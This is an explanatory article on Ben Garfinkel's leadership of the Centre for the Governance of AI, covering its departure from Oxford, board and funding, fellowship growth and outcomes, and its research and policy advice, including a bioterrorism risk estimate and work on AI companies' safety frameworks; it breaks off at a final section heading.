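# Ben Garfinkel's leadership of the Centre for the Governance of AI

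## How did Ben Garfinkel come to lead GovAI, and who oversees it?

AI governance is the study and practice of the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It covers national laws, international agreements and AI companies' decisions about their own systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a nonprofit in this field with its main office in London. Its researchers write for the governments and companies that make decisions about AI, and its fellowships prepare newcomers for work in the field. GovAI says its research focuses mainly on the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security, both today and in more extreme forms later. Ben Garfinkel has led the organisation since 2021.

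Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. According to his GovAI staff profile, *Ben Garfinkel*, his thesis was on the role of economic growth in promoting international security. His other research covers the security implications of AI, the causes of war, and how to forecast risks from technologies that do not exist yet. GovAI's list of publications for 2020 includes one he co-wrote on the "windfall clause", a proposal that AI developers commit in advance to giving away a large part of their profits if those become enormous. In 2021 he published a long report on new cryptographic technologies and their possible political effects.

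### From Yale to Oxford

GovAI grew out of the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which started at Yale in 2016 with Garfinkel as a founding member, and the Governance of AI Program, which followed at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and associate professor at Oxford who had previously taught at Yale, founded GovAI in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). FHI studied humanity's long-term prospects and closed in 2024.

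This history explains why GovAI gives two founding dates. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel wrote that the organisation began ten years earlier, counting from the Yale group. On its website, GovAI has credited Dafoe with founding it in 2018, when the present name was first used. Both dates are defensible, but 2016 is the relevant one for Garfinkel because it is based on the people and the work, and he was there throughout.

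GovAI was small in its last full year inside Oxford, with a core team of nine researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators. It thanked Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council for funding that year. It worked closely with DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Dafoe's main paper of 2020, on how to build AI systems that cooperate well, had six co-authors from DeepMind.

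### The exit in 2021

DeepMind then offered Dafoe a senior role. According to GovAI, Oxford said he could not hold a dual appointment, and the centre could not keep its Oxford affiliation without one. GovAI chose to become an independent nonprofit. It did not give a reason for Oxford's refusal in its announcement.

Before the offer, GovAI's staff had considered leaving Oxford to set up a nonprofit, because they expected much less administrative overhead and more freedom to start new activities. By then, most of the group's members also worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so an Oxford base mattered less than it once had. Oxford's decision seems to have determined the timing of a move that already had some support inside the group.

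The announcement listed Garfinkel with four other FHI colleagues who would probably be "prominently involved", but it did not name him as the next leader. Dafoe was to stay on as a co-leader. By the relaunch on 28 October 2021, the plan had changed. GovAI introduced Garfinkel as its Acting Director and leader, while Dafoe became President, advising and joining research projects. Garfinkel was an obvious internal candidate because he had five years in the group and already headed the AI governance team at FHI. GovAI did not describe a search for the post, either at the relaunch or in its report on the year.

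Garfinkel's first task was to manage GovAI's transition out of Oxford, which he called the key priority of the year in its report for 2021, published in January 2022. The staff completed the departure, changed the management structure and raised $3.8 million for the coming years. They also arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism to act as fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds money and employs staff for a project without its own legal entity. Garfinkel thought leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising and designing programmes.

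Garfinkel kept "Acting" in his title for at least a year and a half. He still had it on 13 May 2023, when Moorhouse and Righetti interviewed him for their podcast Hear This Idea (*Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, 2023). He signed GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) as Director, and by early 2026 he was Executive Director. The last change seems to have been only in title, since GovAI described the job in the same words in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and again a year later, as setting the direction of the organisation and making key decisions.

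### The objection about DeepMind

In 2021, a commenter with the username ofer objected to the plan for Dafoe to co-lead GovAI while working at DeepMind. The objection appeared on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where GovAI had posted its announcement. The commenter pointed out that AI regulation can move Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the questions of when states should exert control over AI companies and with what legal tools. As an employee of one such company, Dafoe would help decide how GovAI handled those questions. The commenter saw "seemingly a severe conflict of interest" in anything GovAI did or avoided doing about regulation.

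The commenter later withdrew the premise that Alphabet is obliged to maximise its share price, but kept the rest of the argument. This weakens the argument only slightly, since an employee can have a stake in how well the company does, whatever it owes its shareholders.

GovAI replied that it had not yet decided how to manage such conflicts, but that people with a clear conflict would probably recuse themselves from the relevant decision, such as how to rank AI companies by how responsibly they behave. It would probably also prevent any single sector, whether industry, policy or academia, from having a majority on the board. GovAI added that its policy work so far had seldom taken a side on whether there should be more or less regulation. After the relaunch, it published a policy of accepting money from philanthropic organisations but not "currently" from private companies. The commenter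 welcomed this but wanted a permanent ban, arguing that the mere prospect of company money can influence an organisation.

In a later, more exact version of the policy, GovAI asked staff and affiliates to recuse themselves from decisions where they had a moderate or strong conflict, and in strong cases to offer no opinion at all. This version must predate GovAI's second separation in 2024, because it still names GovAI's former fiscal sponsor and lists Dafoe as chair of the advisory board. Under it, Garfinkel had the final say within GovAI, but the sponsor's trustees held legal authority. The advisers' recommendations were not binding, although GovAI committed to following them.

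These measures answer part of the objection. Recusal works when there is a definite decision to step back from, such as whether to publish a ranking. It does much less about the choice of topics, which was half of the complaint, because it cannot help if nobody proposes a study that would be awkward for DeepMind. Refusing company donations guards against a different problem, since Dafoe's tie to DeepMind was his job. The rule against sectoral majorities did not stop a DeepMind executive from chairing the board. The change of plan between the announcement and the relaunch, which left Garfinkel in charge and gave Dafoe an advisory role, did most to meet the objection. The commenter argued from incentives and did not cite an instance of Dafoe steering GovAI's work in his employer's favour.

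### A second separation and a formal board

GovAI was still not a separate legal entity. Its sponsor in the later years was Effective Ventures, the charity group that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Effective Ventures' trustees had authority over GovAI. That arrangement ended in 2024. GovAI set up a charitable organisation in the United States and a nonprofit company in the United Kingdom. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)* lists the British company's incorporation date as 7 August 2024. The American parent organisation wholly controls the British company.

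The advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left it. GovAI thanked both for three years of service and did not connect either departure with conflicts of interest. To refill the board, it vetted dozens of candidates and then invited Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge.

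| Period | Members | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | Ajeya Cotra, Allan Dafoe, Tasha McCauley, Toby Ord, Helen Toner | Advisory |
| From the 2024 separation to early 2026 | Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Toby Ord, Helen Toner | Formal board of directors |
| November 2026 | Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Helen Toner | Formal board of directors |

Dafoe's departure removed the formal link that the commenter had worried about. His Oxford Martin School profile, *Allan Dafoe*, still lists him as a GovAI board member, but it evidently predates the change. In November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page listed him only as an affiliate, with a senior post at Google DeepMind, along with three other affiliates from the company. GovAI previously described its advisers as including industry representatives. On its website, it now describes a board from academia,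 philanthropy and the policy community.

The new board, which does not include Garfinkel, is more independent of AI companies than of GovAI's own circle. Ord was Garfinkel's colleague at FHI. Toner was a GovAI affiliate in 2020, as was Ding in 2021, and Ding had written several papers with Dafoe. Directors who know the work well can ask better questions about it, but two of the four directors in late 2026 had once belonged to the network they now oversee.

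The British subsidiary has a separate board, which in early 2026 consisted of Ord and two GovAI employees, Markus Anderljung and Paul Harding. Because employees are the majority on that board, outside supervision of Garfinkel has to come from the American parent. GovAI completed its first financial audit, of its 2024 accounts, in 2025.

Garfinkel was still Executive Director in late November 2026, but other senior roles had changed. John Halstead, who had led the team that studies how AI could contribute to particular harms, was now Director of Research. Anderljung, previously Director of Policy and Research, had become Principal Researcher, and Katherine Gilmore was running operations.

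### The funders

A nonprofit's largest donor may have as much practical influence as its board, even though the board can dismiss the director. GovAI has long had one donor much larger than the rest, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum's reference entry, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given nearly $3 million by July 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, had given over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds over $170,000.

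The gap then widened in absolute terms. The ten grants Open Philanthropy lists between 2020 and February 2025 total about $13 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records a further $2.8 million for general support in June 2025, and there was another award in May of that year. The three grants dated 2024 total $3.5 million, more than half of what GovAI spent that year. This proportion is only a rough guide, because grants do not always cover the year they are made, but it fits GovAI's earlier statement that most of its money had come from Open Philanthropy.

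GovAI's list of large donors for 2024 also included Longview Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors. For 2025 it named Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as institutional donors, and many smaller donors gave through online platforms.

Anonymous gifts make the policy on company money harder for outsiders to check. When the same forum commenter asked about one such donor in the 2021 report, GovAI confirmed that it was a nonprofit with funding from outside the AI industry. The report for 2024 has no comparable description of its anonymous donors.

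GovAI has acknowledged that it depends on a "relatively small number of donors". It planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025 to find more donors and make the organisation more resilient, because much of its budget would be at risk if one large funder changed its priorities. Relying on a small number of donors could also affect GovAI's independence. Its policy rules out any donation that it believes might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work, but GovAI makes that judgement itself, and refusing its largest funder would be very costly.

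## How has GovAI grown, and what do its fellowships achieve?

GovAI spent three times as much in 2025 as in 2023. Its Seasonal Fellowship, a three-month full-time programme for people entering AI governance, grew slightly faster. The figures below come from GovAI's annual reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Staff totals include visiting posts.

| Year | Spending | Full-time staff at year's end | Seasonal Fellows | Fellowship applications |
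|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | about 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | $11.9 million | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

In 2025, GovAI's spending almost doubled while its staff grew by a third. Part of the difference came from a new London office. Spending on facilities and equipment rose from roughly $0.6 million to $2.4 million, or from about 10% of total spending to about 20%, and included a one-off bill for fitting out the office. The fellowship also contributed, because the number of fellows more than doubled and GovAI includes their pay in its staff costs. Outsiders cannot work out what each fellow costs because GovAI breaks down its spending by type of expense, not by programme.

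Much of the hiring was for administration. The operations team more than doubled in 2024, mainly to take over work from GovAI's fiscal sponsor and to handle recruitment. The research team grew from 11 to 17 during 2025. By November 2026, GovAI's team page listed 60 people, without indicating who worked full time. A 2026 advertisement for a director of operations, as reproduced on the recruitment site Jack and Jill, gave a target of 100 staff within two years.

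GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London in April 2025 to gain a larger pool of recruits and closer contact with policymakers and civil society groups. In 2024 it planned to hire one or two policy researchers in Washington and consider a permanent team there if that went well. It ran its first Washington fellowship in October 2025 and was still setting up an office there at the start of 2026. By July 2026, according to its job advertisement for a Head of US Policy, it had six researchers on US policy and hoped to expand to dozens of staff. In late November it had offices in London and Washington and some staff in San Francisco.

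### How a Seasonal Fellowship works

The fellowship began as a four-person cohort with very little structure. Emma Bluemke, who managed research at GovAI for about two years, developed it into a larger programme with regular teaching and career advice.

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* describes a selection process that starts with a written application. Some candidates then take an automated abstract reasoning test of about 20 minutes, and those who get through do a paid work test from home. The last stage is an interview, with reference checks. GovAI sets no formal requirements but looks for relevant expertise, high-quality work, good judgement about which projects to pursue, and openness to feedback. Fellows receive £12,000 for the three months, plus help with travel to London.

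GovAI pairs each research fellow with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before they settle on a proposal. The result can be anything from a journal article to a blog post, as long as it suits an audience relevant to AI governance. Fellows also attend weekly seminars, question invited experts, take skills workshops, comment on one another's drafts and discuss possible jobs with staff. The contacts they make seem to matter, as alumni said in a 2024 survey that their wider professional networks had contributed a lot to their later careers.

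GovAI had 12 fellows in 2022. It was able to take more partly because it found supervisors outside its own staff. In 2025 it added a third annual cohort, in Washington, which is for people who want to work on American AI policy and takes an explicitly bipartisan approach. GovAI planned to host about 100 fellows in 2026. Its *Our Mission*, as it stood that November, put the annual number at more than 100. Washington now has two cohorts a year of about 20 people each.

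The 2025 report puts that year's total at 74 fellows in Garfinkel's introduction but 81 in the section on talent development. The second number fits the rest of the report better, since GovAI describes a 125% increase from 36 fellows in 2024 and calls 100 fellows a rise of nearly 25%. GovAI does not explain the discrepancy.

Competition for places has become intense. GovAI received 28 applications per fellow in 2023, 269 in 2024 and 222 in 2025 (or 243 if there were 74 fellows in 2025). These ratios are approximate because GovAI recruits well ahead, so some people who apply in one year are competing for places in the next. Applications for the winter 2027 fellowship, for example, closed in July 2026. GovAI noticed more applicants in the middle or later part of their careers in 2024, but it did not explain why total applications rose fourteenfold in a year. The total is good evidence of interest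 in the programme, though it is weak evidence of how many applicants could do the work.

### Other routes into the field

GovAI also offers one-year visiting posts, which give people more time to build a research record than a three-month fellowship does. Holders of these posts, called Research Scholars, have considerable freedom to choose their projects and can sometimes take secondments to public bodies. GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and listed 16 in November 2026. It also recruits permanent staff from among them. John Halstead, now Director of Research, was a Research Scholar first.

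The Policy Programme is for people who cannot leave their jobs or studies. GovAI first tried it in early 2023 as an eight-week course to teach current and future US policy practitioners about AI, its risks and the available policy tools. The 2025 version lasted 12 weeks and combined guided reading with workshops and seminars. Sixteen people completed it, and 90% of those who answered a survey said they would strongly recommend it. In autumn 2026, GovAI ran a free version for staff in the US government and think tanks. Participants spent three hours a week reading and two hours in sessions after work.

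GovAI introduced the Applied Track of the Seasonal Fellowship in summer 2026 because organisations in the field increasingly needed people who were not researchers, such as operations and communications staff, managers for research and other programmes, and people to work with policymakers. A fellow on this track might organise a series of events or design a course for officials. Under the original plan, described in GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, fellows would choose a project with a mentor in the first two weeks and carry it out in the next ten. For later intakes, GovAI and partner organisations propose the projects, which gives fellows less control but makes it more likely that somebody wants the result. Past projects have come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and from Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving,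 which both fund GovAI.

A newer post, Entrepreneur-in-Residence, pays someone for a year to start an organisation or project and comes with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. GovAI offers it because it thinks the field has more important work than organisations to do it. Some alumni have already founded organisations, including the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety.

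GovAI planned to pilot a fellowship for senior visitors in 2025, but its account of that year's programmes does not include one. In autumn 2026 it was recruiting a manager whose first-year projects might include such a pilot.

### How much difference does the fellowship make?

GovAI ran its first comprehensive alumni survey in 2024. On average, respondents estimated that the fellowship had advanced their careers by one year and increased their future impact by 50%. Those would be large effects for a three-month programme, but the evidence for them is weak. GovAI did not report how many alumni replied or how it defined impact. Respondents had to guess how their careers would have gone without the fellowship. Alumni who thought the fellowship had helped them may also have been more willing to respond.

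GovAI's figure for later employment is more reliable, since jobs are easier to verify than guesses. A year after their fellowship, about 60% of alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance. Most of the others were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, which in GovAI's count include technical and other AI safety work. GovAI published this figure in early 2026, before the 2025 fellows had been out for a full year, so it describes the smaller cohorts of earlier years. The rate could be lower or higher now that the programme takes about 100 people.

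Neither figure shows how much the fellowship itself contributed. GovAI has hundreds of applicants for each place and selects people who already show promise, so many fellows would probably have found work in the field anyway, perhaps a little later. A useful comparison would be with applicants who reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place. If half of them also had longer-term AI governance jobs a year later, the fellowship could account for about ten percentage points of the 60%. If only a tenth did, it could account for about fifty. GovAI has not published such a comparison.

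The fellowships' effect also depends on who would otherwise have filled the jobs. Hiring a GovAI fellow might change little if a ministry already had several good candidates, but it could matter a great deal if there were none. Garfinkel takes the second view and describes expertise and staffing in key institutions as "uncomfortably scarce". The 18,000 applications are consistent with this, because wanting to enter a field does not make someone ready to advise a government on it. They do suggest that the shortage is now of training or experience rather than interest.

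The closest thing to an outside evaluation is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which analyses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships on AI safety and governance, including 118 from GovAI. Twelve of the GovAI group, or 10.2%, had gone on to another fellowship, close to the average of 11.1% for all nine programmes. Rates ranged from zero in two of the smallest groups to 20.2% at ERA, another research fellowship. Clay regarded these repeat fellowships as a sign of inefficiency, but a commenter argued that changing careers might reasonably take some people three months and others six.

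Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes were still working in AI safety. GovAI's 60% covers only longer-term roles in AI governance, so the two figures are compatible. Clay's estimate is rough because it was produced quickly with AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and the data cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay did not say how many of them would have entered the field without a fellowship, but noted that several programme leaders wanted to know. A grantmaker who replied had found fellowships "a bit puzzling to evaluate".

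There appears to be no public evaluation of GovAI's fellowships that uses a comparison group. GovAI's listing on Giving What We Can's donation platform does not replace one, because Giving What We Can has "varying degrees of information" about the cost-effectiveness of the programmes it supports.

### Where people went

GovAI names its alumni's employers in its reports but does not give the number of alumni at each. In government, fellows have gone to the AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce. Alumni have also worked at think tanks with varied politics, including the AI Now Institute, a critic of large technology companies, and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Others joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models. Research Scholars who left in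 2024 and 2025 went to a similar mix of employers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Some of GovAI's own staff took the same routes. Anne le Roux, who helped set up the independent organisation in 2021, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Bluemke later joined Anthropic to build new programmes. Lennart Heim left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, a research organisation, but kept an affiliation with GovAI. GovAI called Heim "an advertisement for our talent development efforts" because he had arrived as a winter fellow with limited experience and gone on to become a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher. Within about two years he was advising policymakers on computing power as a tool of AI governance. His career shows what the programmes can lead to, but GovAI chose it because it is impressive, so it doesn't show how the typical fellow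 fares.

The favourable view of former fellows' moves to AI companies is that their training is most useful there, for example in helping to write a safety policy, because companies make many of the important decisions about advanced AI before any regulator sees them. People can also take that experience into government later, as Jade Leung did. She helped to found and lead GovAI, worked at OpenAI, and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and an adviser to the British prime minister.

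The less favourable reading is that GovAI has become close to the companies it studies. Its researchers assess the practices of companies that employ their former colleagues, and some of these researchers may hope to work there too. That could make them reluctant to publish harsh findings, even if nobody asks them to hold back. GovAI's recusal rules would be hard to apply to a researcher who only hopes for a job. When people leave GovAI for these companies, fewer skilled people may be left to scrutinise the industry from outside.

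How serious this is depends on how many alumni join AI companies and what they do there. Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni across the nine fellowships, or about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. That share is small, but it excludes people on safety teams, and Clay did not give a separate figure for GovAI. GovAI has since built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve outreach, selection and career support. Publishing the totals by employer and type of role would let outsiders judge how many of its alumni work at the companies.

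## What does GovAI study, and how did it come to advise governments and AI companies?

When it relaunched in October 2021, GovAI described its mission as building "a global research community" to help humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI. In its report for 2023, GovAI said it wanted to help key institutions make better decisions. Two years later, it again referred to a transition, but said it would help "decision-makers" rather than humanity. By November 2026, GovAI was calling itself a think tank for decision-makers in government and industry, and it offered them private analysis as well as published research.

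The research changed too. GovAI sorted its 2021 publications by field, and the largest group was political science and international relations, with seven papers. One was about how countries gain reputations for standing firm in a crisis. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the 1940s debates between governments over international control of nuclear weapons. They found that such radical schemes can win broad support, though that support may be fragile or cynical. Dafoe's work on cooperative AI led to a $15 million foundation for the subject. GovAI also published six papers on law and policy that year, including a review, co-written by Garfinkel, of the powers the US government could use to influence AI.

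In late 2026, most of GovAI's work was about what general-purpose AI means for security and the economy. Its focus areas included risk management at AI companies, the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), competition between the United States and China, and military uses of AI. GovAI no longer listed history or cooperative AI. It still listed economics and international politics, but now framed them as questions for officials, such as which policies could influence AI's effect on jobs.

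### The move into policy work

GovAI set up a Policy Team in August 2022. In *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team*, GovAI argued that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do in the next few years. The team would develop recommendations and leave most of the advocacy to others. Markus Anderljung led the three-person team. Lennart Heim specialised in compute governance, which uses the chips and data centres that AI needs as a point of oversight or control. Jonas Schuett (now Jonas Freund) worked on how AI companies should govern themselves. The team's other initial topic was regulation.

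Anderljung had already advised on the UK's approach to regulating AI during a temporary posting to the Cabinet Office, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank where he is an adjunct fellow.

Demand for such advice grew quickly in 2023, when the British government organised the first global AI Safety Summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute. GovAI wrote memos for British policymakers, lent staff to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and spoke at the summit. That year Anderljung and many co-authors published a paper on frontier AI regulation. They argued that self-regulation by companies was an important first step, but that governments would need to set and enforce standards, possibly by licensing the most capable models.

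In 2024, several AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out what model capabilities the company considers too dangerous and what it will do when they appear. GovAI gave some of these companies feedback on their frameworks. That November, GovAI and the AI Security Institute held a conference on the subject. It brought together about 100 people from companies, universities and civil society and included presentations of 51 papers. GovAI and the institute also jointly researched safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One of their papers outlined how a developer could argue that a model was too weak at hacking to add much risk.

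Anderljung took on a more formal role in 2024 as a vice-chair for the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The code explains how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and Anderljung worked on the part about models that pose systemic risks. Other staff advised the European Commission's research centre on which models and companies the Act covers. Also in 2024, GovAI replaced the Policy Team with a looser system of research areas. By then, policy advice was part of most of its work.

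GovAI gave less attention to the United States in 2024, although it advised the country's standards agency on managing AI risks. In 2025, it took on two Research Scholars to work on American policy and chose more economic policy topics. Amelia Michael, for example, compared the cost of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The totals were similar, and energy was cheaper in the United States. This suggests that American companies are interested in the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies or protection against delays at home. The estimates are provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the Emirates.

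### How one study turned test results into a risk estimate

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not show how likely an attack is. Luca Righetti tried to estimate that likelihood from test results in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). This is threat modelling, which means working out step by step how AI could contribute to a particular harm, and how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate covers only an epidemic started by one person or a very small group with an engineered virus, and leaves out governments, larger groups and other weapons.

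The main scenario involves a hypothetical AI system that, in a controlled trial, would increase by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. It would also help them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judged satisfactory. Righetti assumed that nobody had added new safeguards.

The model divides potential attackers into three groups. The table gives Righetti's central estimates and, in the fourth and last rows, the results of multiplying them. In cells with two figures, the first is for today and the second is for the scenario.

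| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share who would overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 20,000 → 40,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
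| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.60% → 1.21% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.05% → 1.04% |

Across the three groups, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.81% today and 5.68% in the scenario. Righetti estimated that 20% of attacks would cause an epidemic, meaning at least 10,000 deaths, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16% today and 1.14% in the scenario. Righetti's own results, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each input from a range of values.

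Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the totals only work if it is the share who would succeed. The summary also gives 33% instead of 26% for the two larger groups, which would make the results somewhat higher. Righetti assumed that AI's help with planning would not raise this share, because the extra people who got that far would be less able on average, roughly cancelling out the benefit.

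Righetti estimated deaths from records of natural epidemics, with a central figure of 2.5 million per epidemic. The simulations gave a median of 2,000 deaths a year today and 14,000 in the scenario. The US emergency agency values a life at roughly $8.75 million, so the 12,000 additional deaths are valued at about $100 billion a year. Righetti calls these figures expected deaths, a term that normally means an average. The average would be higher than the median because a few of the simulated epidemics are enormous.

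The inputs vary in quality. Righetti drew on past bioterrorism cases, comparisons with rare events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. The data on how many people would attempt an attack are especially sparse, and the estimate for biologists ranges from 0.03 to 3 per million a year. The estimated 20% chance of an epidemic relies heavily on private conversations and is the product of three rough probabilities (40%, 50% and 80%), rounded up from 16%. Righetti withheld some of the reasoning because it was sensitive, which was prudent but makes the estimate harder to check.

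Righetti doubled the rate of attempts in the two larger groups, assuming that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely. Without that change, the same calculation gives a yearly risk of about 0.7%, so nearly half of the increase depends on a guess about motivation. A laboratory trial could do very little to test that guess, because it would measure what AI enables people to do rather than how many of them want to start an epidemic.

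Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the estimates in spring 2025. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.1% today and 0.6% in the scenario. They estimated 2,000 and 8,000 deaths a year, respectively. The specialists' median rose from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti had estimated. The reviewers had read a draft of the reasoning first, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than independent forecasts would be.

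Righetti's 90% range for the scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, and its lower end is the same as the central estimate for today. The policy conclusion is still fairly robust, because a few thousand extra deaths a year would be enough to justify the kind of safeguards Righetti recommended. These would be targeted to preserve AI's benefits for science, and Righetti compared them to requiring seat belts rather than banning cars. The question may also be more urgent than it once seemed. GovAI reports that in a related study Righetti co-wrote, language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

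### Do companies follow their own safety frameworks?

Outsiders usually cannot tell whether an AI company is following its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed that companies pay independent reviewers to check. The paper's 14 authors included Garfinkel and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of GovAI's board.

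The paper describes three levels of ambition for compliance reviews. At the lowest, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company governs itself, and the company announces only that a review took place. At the highest, accountants and subject experts also examine technical systems every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The authors expected reviews to improve compliance and reassure competitors, but they also warned about costs and leaks. In another industry, someone involved in a security review found a weakness and later used it to access a bank's customer data.

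The lowest level would give the public very little, since a company could fail its review, announce that it had taken place and carry on. Even the highest level would test only whether a company keeps its promises. Homewood and colleagues left it to a separate kind of review to judge whether those promises are strong enough.

That question came up in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. The old version implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. The new one dropped that commitment and turned some of the stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. In exchange, it promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

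Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative", because Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They grew more positive on a closer reading, because the old commitment already had an escape clause and the new risk reports would also cover some models Anthropic used only internally. They still objected that Anthropic would largely judge itself, with outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Garfinkel was among those who commented on the article.

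Williams and Freund judged overall that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. This is persuasive if Anthropic would never have paused, which they already thought likely. But they acknowledged that breaking the promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps intervention by regulators. If that pressure might have made Anthropic keep its word, giving up the promise was a real loss, and better reporting only partly makes up for it.

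### Jobs and government offices

In 2023, GovAI hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on automation and jobs. In a 2025 study of American companies, he and his co-authors estimated what share of each workforce's tasks language models could substantially speed up. According to GovAI, the average was 17% for language models alone and 47% if companies partly built them into other software. These figures are estimates of what is technically possible and are not forecasts of job losses. Manning also worked on a randomised trial of legal work, which measured actual performance and found productivity gains of 34% to 140% on most of the tasks tested.

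In October 2026, GovAI published a survey of 185 officials. Most government workers were using AI every day for routine tasks, but doubts about its accuracy and security held back wider use. That autumn, GovAI also featured work on autonomous drones and on the possibility that AI could compress years of progress into months.

### What has the advice changed?

The formal roles are the easiest part of GovAI's policy work to verify. Anderljung helped draft the European code, staff worked inside British departments, and the economist Anton Korinek gave a written statement to a US Senate forum on AI and jobs. These roles gave GovAI's people a chance to influence decisions, but the roles alone do not show what would have been different without them. GovAI's annual reports do not attribute any provision of the code to Anderljung.

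GovAI reports that witnesses cited the 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation in testimony to both houses of Congress, and that an international scientific report on AI safety also cited it. These citations are evidence that people used the research, but a witness may cite a paper to support a view they already held, and legislators may ignore the witness.

GovAI's broader claims are harder to assess. It said that Heim's research on compute "has shaped AI policy in both the US and UK", but did not name a decision that the research changed. It also noted that the US government was exploring measures discussed in GovAI's 2023 work on compute, including a proposal that cloud companies verify their customers' identities. The government order that GovAI linked to dates from January 2021, so official interest in the idea preceded that work, though GovAI may have helped to develop it.

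It is similarly hard to tell whether Williams and Freund influenced Anthropic. In April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. This partly addressed the complaint Williams and Freund had made in March, but Anthropic did not say what prompted the change, and others may have made the same complaint. Earlier in April, it had credited unnamed "readers" with pointing out unclear language elsewhere in the policy.

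Most of GovAI's advice to companies is not public. GovAI has said that it gave feedback to "some" companies on their safety frameworks, but its annual reports neither name them nor reproduce the comments. There is a good reason for this, since companies probably share drafts more freely in private, but it prevents outsiders from comparing GovAI's recommendations with what a company eventually adopted. GovAI could publish its comments once a framework is final, at least where the company agrees.

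The secrecy is also relevant to an objection to Dafoe's DeepMind job that a commenter raised in 2021 under *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. Outsiders can, to some extent, check published work for bias towards a company. The article on Anthropic, for instance, criticises a leading company by name and in detail. But outsiders have no comparable way to tell whether GovAI is equally frank in private, or whether it treats all the companies alike.

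## What does Garfinkel think the field should work on?

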